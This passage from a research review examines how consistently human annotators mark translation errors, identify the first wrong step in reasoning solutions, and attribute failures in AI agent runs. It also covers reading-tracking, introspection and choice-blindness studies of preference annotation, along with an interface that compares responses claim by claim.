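Showing annotators two translations side by side had a larger effect on their error marks. Two translations of the same source often contain identical words, so Song and colleagues could check whether an annotator who marked those words in one translation also marked them in the other. For Chinese to English, annotators did so only 27% of the time when they saw one translation at a time, but 68% of the time when they saw two side by side. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Consistency also improved by about 20 percentage points between translations that had not appeared together. Marks on a single text therefore depend heavily on what the annotator happens to notice or object to that day.

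Annotators also marked different errors when they saw translations side by side instead of one at a time. In the Chinese-to-English translations, marked major accuracy errors rose from 2,120 to 3,027, minor style errors fell from 3,678 to 1,572, and the total number of marks fell by about a quarter. Some annotators had only reclassified the same problem, for instance from style to accuracy, but when the researchers reviewed 50 segments from one system, they found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked before. English-to-German marks changed much less. Timing may also have contributed to the differences, because the one-at-a-time marks date from 2023 and the side-by-side marks from 2024.

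Song and colleagues compared the translation that the marks favored with the one the same people chose without marking. With ties counted as a third outcome, the two matched in 55% of cases when annotators had marked one translation at a time and 63% when they had marked side by side. Given how often each method produced ties, unrelated judgments would match about 40% of the time. So the marks carry information about the choice, but they often favor the other translation. Much of this mismatch could be noise, since people agreed so little on the choices themselves. Even so, a developer who infers preferences from marks on single responses would often get a different answer from one who asks for a choice.

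### Correcting earlier marks

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave professional translators a set of finished marks to correct, which helped separate missed errors from real disagreement as causes of low overlap. The translators could keep, change or delete each mark and add new ones. Some received their own earlier marks and others a colleague's, without being told whose they were. In one document per language pair, the researchers also added false marks on random unmarked words.

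| | Own marks | Colleague's marks | False marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, Chinese to English | 81% | 62% | 13% |
| Kept, English to German | 83% | 67% | 25% |
| Changed, Chinese to English | 8% | 13% | 5% |
| Changed, English to German | 6% | 12% | 4% |
| Deleted, Chinese to English | 11% | 25% | 82% |
| Deleted, English to German | 10% | 21% | 71% |

Annotators kept or adjusted at least three quarters of a colleague's marks, but fewer than a third of the false ones. They also added new marks equal to 55–59% of the colleague's original number. Even people reviewing their own work added 30–41%. This strongly suggests that much of the low overlap in translation marking comes from annotators leaving errors unmarked, while real disagreement seems to play a smaller part. Annotators deleted 21–25% of a colleague's marks, but they also deleted about 10% of their own, so only some of those deletions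 reflect a difference between people.

False marks on random words are probably easier to reject than a colleague's mistaken but plausible complaint, so annotators may have accepted some of them out of deference. Individuals also varied widely, and one English-to-German annotator kept 79% of the false marks.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also suggests that annotators miss errors. Its annotators, who were highly skilled professional translators, found 90% of the errors that WMT's ESA annotators had marked, while the WMT annotators had found only 21% of the errors that the translators marked.

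Riley and colleagues measured overlap with character-level F1, a version of overlap F1 that counts characters instead of words. A shared character gets only half credit if the annotators disagree about the error's severity. In the trip example, two annotators who mark "25 minutes" and "4 hours 25 minutes" score 0.71 if both call the error major, but 0.36 if one calls it minor.

Two annotators working from scratch had agreement scores between 0.31 and 0.35. The score rose to between 0.36 and 0.39 for two sets of corrected marks from separate people. Riley and colleagues take this as a sign of better marks. Part of the rise may occur because people who mark more text overlap more by chance, which the measure doesn't correct for. But agreement about which translation was better was also higher with the corrected marks, and extra coverage alone would not obviously explain that.

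*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports a character overlap of 0.43 between human annotators for both MQM and ESA. Its version of the measure ignores severity, so it should give higher scores than Riley and colleagues' version. With both methods, annotators agreed more on major errors than on minor ones.

### Errors near the end

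These studies offer little direct evidence on whether annotators miss more errors late in a text. The closest evidence is from Kim and colleagues, who found that about 50% of marks fell in the first or last fifth of a segment, compared with the 40% expected if marks were spread evenly. But they counted the two ends together, so annotators could have marked many errors at the start and few at the end, or the reverse.

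Annotation procedures may hide late errors. The MQM instructions in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) limit annotators to five errors per segment. An annotator who marks errors in reading order and reaches five will leave the rest of the segment unmarked, however serious the later errors are. Kocmi and colleagues mention that organisers of the 2023 MQM evaluation removed paragraphs from the ends of some long documents, so annotators never saw them.

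Longer texts seem harder to annotate. In Song and colleagues' side-by-side comparisons, people agreed most on the shortest segments, though agreement didn't fall steadily as segments got longer. Kocmi and colleagues' annotators complained that some documents were too long, and Almaghout and colleagues list fatigue as a possible cause of low agreement that still needs research. None of these findings shows that annotators' attention drops towards the end of a text.

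Kim and colleagues have released their annotations, so anyone could count early and late marks separately, but a low count near the end could mean that the translations had fewer errors there. Planted errors avoid this problem because researchers know where each one is. Kocmi and colleagues could compare how often annotators marked nonsense phrases near the start of documents with how often they marked them near the end. However, random words are much easier to spot than a wrong conversion of decimal hours, so a test for late errors should also include plausible mistakes.

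### From translations to chatbot responses

The biggest difference is that a translation has a source text, while most chatbot responses have nothing equivalent. Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018) explain in *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* that annotators need the source to judge accuracy but not fluency. An annotator can check the trip calculation by doing the arithmetic, but checking a medical or legal claim may take an hour of research. If professional translators leave many errors unmarked even with the source in front of them, chatbot annotators probably leave more factual errors unmarked.

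Whether a hedge belongs in a translation also depends on the source text. A translator who drops "I may be missing something" from the original has made an omission, and one who inserts it where the original lacks it has made an addition. In a chatbot response, whether the hedge belongs depends on how certain the answer is and what the reader wants. That is closer to a question of style, on which translators agree less. In Almaghout and colleagues' MQM data, span agreement (F1) was 0.37 for mistranslation, 0.19 for awkward wording and zero for register, the level of formality. Rare error types tend to score lower, which may explain part of the gap, especially for register.

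Annotators can agree closely even on language variety when they have a clear rule. Almaghout and colleagues estimate that 60% of the English to Egyptian Arabic translations were actually in Modern Standard Arabic. The guidelines told annotators to give any translation in the wrong language a score of zero, and agreement on scores exceeded 0.90. A company could get similar agreement on hedges by telling annotators to penalise every unnecessary one, but that agreement would show only that annotators had followed the rule, and users might not mind the hedges.

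The benefits of marking side by side may carry over only partly to chatbot responses. Two translations of one source say nearly the same thing, so differences stand out, whereas two chatbot responses may use different facts, examples and structure. Song and colleagues found smaller gains in consistency when translations had less wording in common. Marking side by side should therefore help most when researchers write pairs that differ only in the opening or only in the ending, and less with the pairs that companies collect for training.

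## How annotators find the first wrong step in reasoning

Step-by-step solutions to maths and science problems avoid some of the difficulties of free highlighting. The steps are already separate, so annotators don't have to choose where a span begins and ends, and whether a step is correct depends little on taste. Researchers usually simplify the task further by asking only for the first wrong step. Trained annotators still choose different steps surprisingly often, partly because "the first wrong step" can mean several things.

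### The rules behind PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI collected PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on individual reasoning steps. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to 12,000 difficult maths problems from the MATH dataset, with one step per line. Annotators then labelled steps in 75,000 of these solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Several later projects borrowed its labelling rules.

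Lightman and colleagues define the labels in two slightly different ways. In their main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is unclear, such as one that is subtly misleading or a technically valid but poor suggestion. In their summary of the annotators' instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step must also make progress towards the solution, and all other steps are negative. A subtly misleading step is therefore neutral under the main text's definition but probably negative under the instructions.

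The difference also affects how annotators label hedges such as "I may be missing something," which is not incorrect but makes no progress. Under the instructions, an annotator would label this hedge neutral if they found it reasonable and negative if they found it inappropriate.

In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, annotators judged several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and solutions often contained long runs of neutral steps. In the main phase, annotators received a complete solution, and the task ended at the first step they marked negative.

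Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their current reward model rated highly, because these would be most useful for training it. Only 13% of solutions in the main phase had the correct final answer. Annotators could see the correct answer, so they could often tell that a solution was wrong from its last line before checking any steps. Lightman and colleagues thought that seeing the answer would help annotators clear up their own misunderstandings. Annotators could not see a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one method.

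To qualify for the main phase, annotators had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. For each question, the researchers had marked which steps could reasonably be called incorrect, so a question could have more than one acceptable choice.

### What stopping leaves out

Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for ending the labeling at the first error. They wanted a fair comparison with outcome supervision, and labels on later mistakes would have given process supervision a larger advantage. Stopping there also keeps the annotators' work similar under the two methods, since someone who judges a whole solution without an answer key has to look for its first mistake anyway.

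Another reason is that later steps are hard to judge. Suppose a solution to the trip problem gives the driving time as 3.5 hours instead of 3.75, then adds the half-hour stop to get 4 hours. The addition is correct but the total is wrong, so annotators could reasonably label that step either way. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues had annotators stop at the first wrong step to avoid such cases.

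As a result, steps after the first error have no label. If a solution contains a small slip in its second line and a serious, unrelated mistake in its ninth, annotators label only the slip. A late error gets a label when every step before it is correct, as in Response B. But a collection of mostly wrong solutions will have few labels on correct steps near the end. Tyen and colleagues included some solutions with correct answers partly to supply these labels.

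In *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), a model answered questions using tools such as web search and a calculator. When it took a wrong step, the annotator rewrote that step and the model continued from the corrected version. Annotators could therefore keep labelling after the first mistake, and later steps didn't inherit it. However, because the model took those later steps after receiving help, they can't show whether the original attempt would have gone wrong a second time.

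### How often annotators name the same step

Annotators can agree almost perfectly when the problems are simple. Tyen and colleagues had at least three people check each of 1,200 solutions to four kinds of task: sorting words, tracking objects that change hands, logical deduction and multi-step arithmetic. The annotators had guidelines but no special expertise. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.979 and 0.998. The researchers had picked tasks where mistakes were likely to be unambiguous, so these figures are close to the best anyone could expect.

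Annotators can agree this closely and still miss mistakes. Of the 300 arithmetic solutions, 255 had a wrong final answer, but annotators identified a wrong step in 238. At least 17 solutions therefore had a wrong answer and no recorded mistake. The annotators may have missed the same errors, or the automatic grading, which required an exact match, may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected format.

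Agreement is much lower on hard problems. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test for AI models. In a pilot, six annotators independently judged 18 solutions after seeing worked examples and a training video. The table shows how often two annotators gave the same judgment.

| Judgment | Pairwise agreement |
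|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 0.930 |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 0.859 |
| Which step is the first error | 0.434 |
| Which step, allowing a difference of one | 0.643 |

The pilot had only six questions, so the figures could easily change in a larger study. The increase from 0.434 to 0.643 also overstates how close the annotators were, because two people choosing steps at random would land within one step of each other far more often than on the same step. But Yeadon and colleagues found that neighbouring steps were often both defensible as the first error, so carelessness doesn't explain all the disagreement.

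The annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach, finds that it doesn't work and drops it. Yeadon and colleagues then settled on the rule that trying an unsuccessful approach is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is. Applying the rule still requires judgment. One annotator might read "perhaps energy is conserved here" as a claim and another as a suggestion, so a hedge could change whether a false idea counts as an error.

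In the main study, physicists labelled 174 solutions, and two language models separately produced labels through a structured debate. When both sets of labels marked a wrong step, they marked the same one in 51.4% of cases, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. A kappa-style correction for chance gives about 0.43. Because this compares physicists with models, it doesn't show how well physicists agree with one another under the final rules.

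Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, report higher agreement on 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems, but they measured it after discussion. Three people marked the first wrong step in each solution. If they disagreed, they saw one another's marks and reasons and could change their own, over two rounds. The researchers then discarded solutions on which all three still differed, along with those that had a wrong answer but no marked error. These exclusions removed about 15% of the data. Among the remaining solutions, all three annotators agreed on 76.4% and two of the three agreed on the other 23.6%. (The separate figures for the nine subjects average about 81% for full agreement, which doesn't match the reported total.)

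Sun and colleagues' annotators agreed less on flawed solutions than on sound ones. In physics, all three agreed on 93.4% of the sound solutions and 79.9% of the flawed ones. This is partly because agreeing on a flawed solution means picking the same step, out of about 14 in a flawed solution of typical length. The number of steps depends on how a solution is divided, and some models put several inferences into one paragraph, so Sun and colleagues had a language model divide all the solutions into steps of similar size before anyone judged them.

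### Three places to put the same failure

Some disagreement remains even if everyone reads carefully, because annotators may be looking for different things. Consider this problem: a van drives 120 km at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 40 km/h. What is its average speed for the whole trip? The drive out takes two hours and the return takes three, so the answer is 240 ÷ 5 = 48 km/h. A model might instead write:

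| Line | Text | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The van covers 240 km in total. | True |
| 2 | That is about 130 miles. | False (it is about 149), but never used |
| 3 | The average of 60 and 40 is 50. | True, but the wrong quantity |
| 4 | So the average speed for the trip is 50 km/h. | False, and the final answer |

The first false step is line 2. Yeadon and colleagues ask for the earliest false claim, whether or not it affects the result and even if the solution later corrects it. They chose this rule because they expected people to be less reliable at judging which step had caused the outcome. An annotator working on PRM800K should also stop at line 2, and the label would then not show why the answer is wrong.

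The first wrong step often doesn't affect the final answer. In Yeadon and colleagues' data, 24 solutions reached the correct answer despite containing an error. In 22 of them, the error was in an abandoned or corrected line of reasoning, a side remark, or a calculation that didn't change the answer. Only two had a serious flaw in the main argument. In Tyen and colleagues' logical deduction tasks, at least 39 of the 45 solutions with correct answers had a wrong step.

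The error began in line 3, which calculated something the question didn't ask for. The line is true, so someone who checks each step against the earlier ones will accept it and object only to line 4. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between where an error enters a solution and where it becomes visible.

Wang and colleagues use two yes-or-no tests. Step i passes the first (Iᵢ = 1) if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and passes the second (Oᵢ = 1) if it properly supports the next step. A checker that only looks back stops at the first step that fails the first test. Their method also stops at any step that passes the first test but fails the second, so it sometimes stops earlier and never later. If line 2 were absent, line 3 would pass the first test and fail the second, because the average of two speeds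 doesn't establish the average speed of a trip. The method then compares possible sources of the error, partly by rewriting each one and checking whether the inconsistency disappears.

In tests with language models, looking both back and ahead helped most on long chains of reasoning. On the shortest version of an artificial addition task, Wang and colleagues' method, which looks in both directions, scored 98.4%, and a method that only looked back scored 99.4%. On the longest version, the scores were 56.5% and 46.6%. Gains were smaller on ordinary school maths, where the method located zero to six percentage points more of the errors, depending on the model. The study did not test people, but an annotator who labels steps in order without looking ahead would face the same problem.

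For failed runs of AI agents, *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure. By this definition, line 4 is the decisive error. Line 2 is incorrect but did not contribute to the failure, and line 3 contributed but is not itself incorrect.

People could still disagree about this target. Suppose the solution continued with a check that gave 48 km/h for 240 km in 5 hours, but the difference was dismissed as rounding. Line 4 would still be the target under the definition, because it was the earliest contributing error. An annotator might reasonably blame the dismissal instead, since it rejected the correct answer after the check had produced it.

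### Steps that are true but unjustified

Labelling rules also differ on steps that are true but unexplained. If the van solution had stated, without explanation, that the average speed must be below 50 km/h, Yeadon and colleagues' rules would not count this as an error, because the claim is true. *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of maths solutions in which people marked the earliest error, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Under PRM800K's instructions, the annotator would decide whether the step was reasonable and easy to verify.

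*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule than PRM800K. The researchers had a model write each step of a proof both in ordinary language and in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They try to exclude purely technical failures, then label the first step that the computer can't confirm as incorrect. Every later step is also incorrect by definition, whereas PRM800K would leave it unlabelled.

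Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that this rule explains why a checker trained on their data often marked errors earlier than the human labels in ProcessBench. The number of these early marks rose from 158 to 236 and then to 379 over three stages of training. However, the training data also changed between the first two stages, and nobody has examined whether the early marks fall on true but unjustified steps. If the explanation is right, some of the checker's apparent mistakes reflect a disagreement about what counts as an error.

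### Finding the decisive error in agent runs

The decisive step matters most for AI agents, which carry out a task through many actions, such as searching the web, running code and passing messages to other agents. Early mistakes may do no harm, because an agent can detect a failed search and try another. To fix the system, a developer needs to know which mistake it failed to recover from.

For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts read records of failed runs. They named the agent mainly responsible, the step where it made the mistake, and the reason. They marked the labels they were unsure of, settled those by discussion, and then reviewed one another's work.

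*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) used three annotators, each with at least a year's experience of building and debugging multi-agent systems. Before any discussion, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the decisive step. The published labels are the ones all three accepted after discussing the cases.

An alpha of 0.64 is fairly high for such a difficult judgment. It gives some reason to doubt Yeadon and colleagues' expectation that annotators would judge causes less reliably than they would find the first false claim. But the two studies used different material and measures, and a record of separate actions may be easier to diagnose than a page of physics. To test this directly, researchers could have the same people mark both the first false claim and its cause in the same solutions.

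Long runs take time to read, and the collections are becoming too large for a few experts. Who&When Pro, a successor to the 2025 study, contains 12,000 failed runs, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). Some researchers now use language models for the first pass. *ReCast* (2026) had three models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, identify the root-cause step in each of 1,496 failed runs. All the valid answers agreed in 766 cases, or 51%, and two of three agreed in another 346. The remaining 384 runs, about a quarter, went to manual review. Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement among people who work separately, because models may make the same mistakes.

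Annotators also disagree about what kind of error an agent run contains. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people decided which of 17 kinds of error each run contained. They agreed on 86.8% of these decisions, but kappa was only 0.472, presumably because most kinds of error are absent from most runs.

### When the checker knows the answer

Yeadon and colleagues also tested whether knowing the final answer changes where a checker places the fault. The checkers, eight language models, read 237 solutions to physics questions and reported the first wrong step, if any. Some prompts included no answer, and others included the correct answer and described it as correct.

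With the correct answer, checkers found the first wrong step in 37.9% of flawed solutions, up from 26.1% without it, averaged over the models. They also chose a later step more often, in 34.7% of flawed solutions, up from 20.9%. They may have worked backwards from the wrong conclusion and stopped at the first problem they met, though the experiment doesn't establish this. On the 24 solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning, there was no evidence that having the answer helped. The share in which checkers detected an error fell by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0).

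In a further experiment, Yeadon and colleagues asked seven of the models to check 50 sound solutions. With each solution they supplied a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, and described it as correct. The share of solutions in which the models reported an error was 58 percentage points higher than when they were given the true answer. In 165 of the 199 cases where a model changed its verdict from sound to flawed, it placed the error in a middle step of the reasoning rather than in the conclusion. The models were therefore reporting specific faults in reasoning that the researchers had labelled sound.

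Checkers could also miss real errors when given a false answer. Yeadon and colleagues took 82 flawed solutions and presented each one's own wrong answer as correct. Checkers then reported an error 65.9 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when given no answer. In 177 cases, a checker had found the exact first error without seeing an answer, but it accepted the solution in 98 of these when given the false one. More capable models were no less susceptible. Anthropic's Fable 5 reported an error in 83.3% of the flawed solutions without an answer and in 19.2% with the false one.

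All these checkers were language models, and none of the studies here ran the same test on people. There is reason to suspect that people would do something similar. An annotator who knows that a solution's answer is wrong knows it contains an error, and may settle for the first step that looks odd. In Wu's experiment, most annotators justified a choice they had not made, so people can evidently give reasons for a verdict someone else supplied. But an annotator who can do the calculation may trust their own result over the answer key, and one who can't find a mistake may say so.

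This possibility matters for PRM800K, whose annotators saw the correct answer and mostly read solutions that had reached a different one. If people respond as the models did, seeing the answer helped them notice errors but also led them to mark some errors too late, at steps nearer the end of the solution. This is hard to check with existing labels. Yeadon and colleagues' reference labels came from people and models who knew the answer, which, they acknowledge, could have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions that reached the correct answer.

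False answer keys also occur outside experiments. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged that the official answers to 16 were incorrect or made no physical sense. They corrected those answers before using the questions, but an annotator given the originals would have had a misleading key for about one question in six.

Researchers could test annotators by randomly giving them no answer, the correct answer or a plausible wrong one for the same set of solutions. Some solutions should be sound, and the others should contain errors that the researchers planted, so that the true location of each error doesn't depend on another annotator's judgment. In the trip example, an annotator told that 4 hours 25 minutes was correct might find a fault in Response A's arithmetic, or take "I may be missing something" as a sign that the model went wrong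 from the start.

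## What annotators read, and whether their stated reasons explain their choices

Besides collecting highlights, researchers have recorded which words annotators looked at before choosing, and have tested whether people can explain their own choices. The reading records suggest that annotators are more likely to see a hedged opening than an error late in the response. The tests give some grounds for distrusting people's stated reasons, but less than the headline figures suggest.

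### Unread endings

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, built an annotation page that blurs all the text. A word becomes legible only when the annotator moves the mouse over it, so the pointer's path records what the annotator read and for how long. They recruited 300 people online, who judged ten pairs of responses each, and three people judged every pair. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences that Anthropic released in 2022. The responses averaged 130 to 140 words.

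Annotators skipped an average of 21.71 words (roughly 17%) in the response they rejected and 15.63 words (roughly 11%) in the one they chose. They rarely skipped words at the beginning and skipped more as the response went on, especially in rejected responses. These counts probably include only words that the pointer never touched. By a stricter measure, annotators rested the pointer for at least 160 milliseconds on only 55% of the words, partly because people pass quickly over words like "a" and "the".

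de Langis and colleagues suspect that annotators recognise the weaker response early and stop reading it. But someone who stops for another reason, such as boredom, also misses whatever the ending had in its favour, and may reject the response because of that. The averages fit both explanations.

If an annotator never read an ending, its wording can't have caused the choice. Suppose an annotator working on a blurred page reads Response B as far as "4.25 hours", stops, and picks a winner. If B's last sentence were replaced with any other sentence of the same length, this annotator would see the same words and have no basis for choosing differently. The ending's length could still matter, because blurred text takes up visible space, and so could the annotator's guess about what the ending says. On an ordinary page, a reader might also glimpse a number or a bold heading without reading the sentence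 around it.

This reasoning applies only to annotators who stopped early. A late error can still affect everyone who reaches it, and the skipping figures suggest that annotators look at most of a typical response.

Pairs of annotators who agreed had covered about as much of the text (58% of the words) as pairs who disagreed (57%). de Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of the labels. However, two annotators who both stop reading before an error in the last line may well agree, so agreement is a poor test of whether skimming makes annotators miss late errors. Overall agreement was also low, with an alpha of 0.25, which means that two annotators chose the same response about 62% of the time if annotators picked each side equally often.

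The method may itself encourage skipping, since every word takes effort to uncover and people may give up sooner than they would on a normal page. Annotators read at about 180 to 190 words a minute, and some pilot participants complained that the mouse slowed them down. On the other hand, de Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of the items to spare their annotators, so PreferRead contains few of the long answers whose endings people are probably most likely to skip.

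Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, found a similar pattern without blurring anything. They used webcams to estimate where 59 crowd workers looked while questioning language models about topics the workers had picked. On average, the workers gave more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest. With longer responses, they spent more of their time on the early part and moved through the text more slowly.

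Layout also affected what people looked at. When two responses appeared side by side, users concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand one, and on the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines of the left-hand one. A hedged opening might therefore get more attention on the right, which is a good reason to randomise positions in any test of hedging.

Individual users varied widely around these averages. Some read steadily to the end, some turned back partway through, and some barely read the response. Webcam tracking is also imprecise. Chang and colleagues removed 24 workers after checking for low viewing and weak summaries of the conversation, so the remaining data probably understate how much people skip.

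### What a long look means

A long look at a passage doesn't show that the passage decided the annotator's choice. People linger on a word because it is difficult, surprising, pleasing or wrong, or because they have stopped to think about something else. One PreferRead annotator spent a long time on the odd claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, then chose the response that contained it.

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory eye tracker to record 24 people as they read two responses in turn and then picked one. Readers spent slightly longer on each word of rejected responses than of preferred ones (a standardised difference of 0.20). They might have been lingering on faults. Word length doesn't explain the difference, because the preferred responses had longer words, which take more time to read.

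But Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used the original dataset's labels, so "rejected" responses are those that earlier annotators ranked lower, not necessarily those that these 24 readers liked less. A program that predicts reading times from text alone also predicted longer times for the rejected responses, with a difference of 0.12. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from the wording, such as clumsy or unusual phrasing. When the researchers looked only at pairs on which all three readers agreed, the readers' times still differed but the program's predictions showed no clear difference, so something about judging the responses may also slow readers down.

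Annotators can also look longer at a response because they have already chosen it. In PreferRead, annotators returned to a section they had left in 54% of trials. They went back to the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%. Of the annotators who re-read anything, 74% finished on the response they chose. de Langis and colleagues interpret this as a last check before submitting. If so, much of the time annotators spent on the chosen response came after they had decided, and what they read then can't have caused the decision.

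Annotators who made the same choice did not focus on many of the same words. For each pair of annotators, de Langis and colleagues divided the number of words both focused on by the number at least one focused on. The result averaged 0.16 for pairs who made the same choice and 0.13 for pairs who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Two people who each picked 28% of the words at random would also score about 0.16. Annotators may make the same choice after focusing on different passages, or the pointer may be too crude a guide to what they were thinking about.

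Reading records are still useful for predicting choices. Chang and colleagues trained a simple model on features such as how far and how long people read. In 64% of cases, it correctly predicted which of two responses a user preferred, compared with about 55% for models that had only the text. But people tend to read more of a response they like, so the prediction would work even if they had formed their preference while reading the first sentence.

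### Reasons given after the choice

An alternative is to ask annotators why they preferred a response. PreferRead's annotators picked a reason from a short list that included "More Helpful" and "More Accurate". An annotator who never reached B's last line could still tick "More Accurate". Annotators may not even mean factual accuracy by that phrase, since Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found that evaluators often conflated correctness, relevance and evidential support.

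Psychology offers a more basic reason to doubt people's explanations of their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. People may see something and respond to it without knowing that it affected them. When asked for a reason, they give one that seems plausible for such a choice. In one experiment, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they instead described differences in the stockings.

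On this account, a stated reason is likely to be right when the real cause is obvious. A wrong travel time is an obvious reason to reject Response B, so an annotator who rejected B for that reason would probably say so. But an annotator who noticed the error and was really put off by the tone of B's first sentence might give the same explanation, because the error sounds like a better reason. A researcher who reads only the explanations can't tell these two annotators apart.

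*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputes this view, calling Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and arguing that their data could reflect participants' guesses about what the experimenters wanted. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, as homes or films do, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers inferred each person's method from their choices and compared it with the report. Accuracy varied a lot, but participants were often highly accurate, and more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

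Annotators may therefore know that they care more about accuracy than about tone without knowing which sentence made a response seem accurate. A person comparing homes can see the rent and the number of rooms as separate facts, but a reader has to form an impression of accuracy from the whole text, and a confident opening may contribute to it as much as a correct figure.

### Defending a choice that someone else made

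Wu tested annotators with a method called choice blindness, which psychologists first used with photographs of faces. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF, and Wu swapped four of each person's choices before asking for reasons. The annotators missed 91% of the swaps.

Wu also examined which response each of the 200 written reasons described:

| What the participant wrote | Trials | Share |
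|---|---|---|
| That this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had actually chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| General praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

The third row is the clearest evidence of invented reasons. One participant had chosen a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

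In the 69 trials in the second row, the larger group, people defended the response they had really chosen while looking at the other one. They may have remembered their reasons and written them down without reading the page closely. Some may also have noticed the swap and said nothing. In a questionnaire at the end, nine participants described the manipulation even though they had not objected to any of their own swaps. The 91% figure therefore measures how often people did not object. Clear cases of people inventing reasons for a choice they hadn't made came to about one in five. Language models did the sorting, with manual checks, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

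The setting also made swaps hard to notice. The justification page showed only one response, without its original A or B label, so participants couldn't compare the two again. Many of their preferences were probably weak, since their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and someone who barely prefers one response can easily defend the other.

Participants didn't mark spans in this experiment either. Their justifications for undetected swaps were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write, so giving a fluent reason doesn't prove that it guided the choice. The experiment doesn't show how often people are wrong about their reasons for choices they really made.

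People seem harder to mislead about specific passages. When Riley and colleagues showed translators false error marks, the median translator kept only 8.8% of them for Chinese to English and 13.5% for English to German. The translators had instructions to correct what they saw, so they didn't differ from Wu's participants only in judging passages rather than whole responses. A fairer comparison would ask annotators to highlight what they disliked in two responses, then move one of their highlights to a different sentence and ask them to explain it. If they objected much more often than Wu's participants did, researchers could trust highlights more than general reasons.

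### Comparing claims instead of paragraphs

If annotators miss late errors because they don't finish reading, a different display might help. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to break each response into short claims, each containing one piece of information. The interface lists the two sets of claims side by side, fades those that seem less relevant to the question, and draws lines between similar ones. Annotators can still read the full responses.

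In the trip example, the interface would probably list "The trip takes 4 hours 15 minutes" for A and "The trip takes 4 hours 25 minutes" for B, with a line between them. Even an annotator who would never have reached B's last sentence would see at once that the answers conflict. But the hedge "I may be missing something" contains no information about the trip, so the software might fade it or place it far from the answer it qualifies. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their design suits factual comparisons but is a poor fit for judging tone, style or coherence.

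They tested it on 160 people, who each judged five pairs with the new interface and five with an ordinary one. Accuracy was 66.3% with the claims and 61.6% without them. The gain was larger, at 6.4 percentage points, among the 138 participants who remained after the researchers excluded those who rated themselves completely certain. Judging took an average of 18 seconds longer with the new interface.

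"Accuracy" means choosing the response that the HH-RLHF label favours. De Langis and colleagues note that each label came from a single annotator, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time. A higher score may therefore mean that people judged better, or only that they agreed more with the earlier annotators. The experiment also used only ten pairs, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect on the result. None of the pairs needed specialist knowledge.

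The software may also have pushed people towards the same answer by deciding which claims to fade. In a smaller follow-up with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface and 63% without the fading, a difference too small to be conclusive with so few participants. Shi and colleagues kept the original text available because of the risk of bias. One participant warned that people might study the claims and never read the response as a whole. If so, annotators who used to skip the endings of responses would instead miss the transitions, caveats and tone.

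### When there may be no preference to explain

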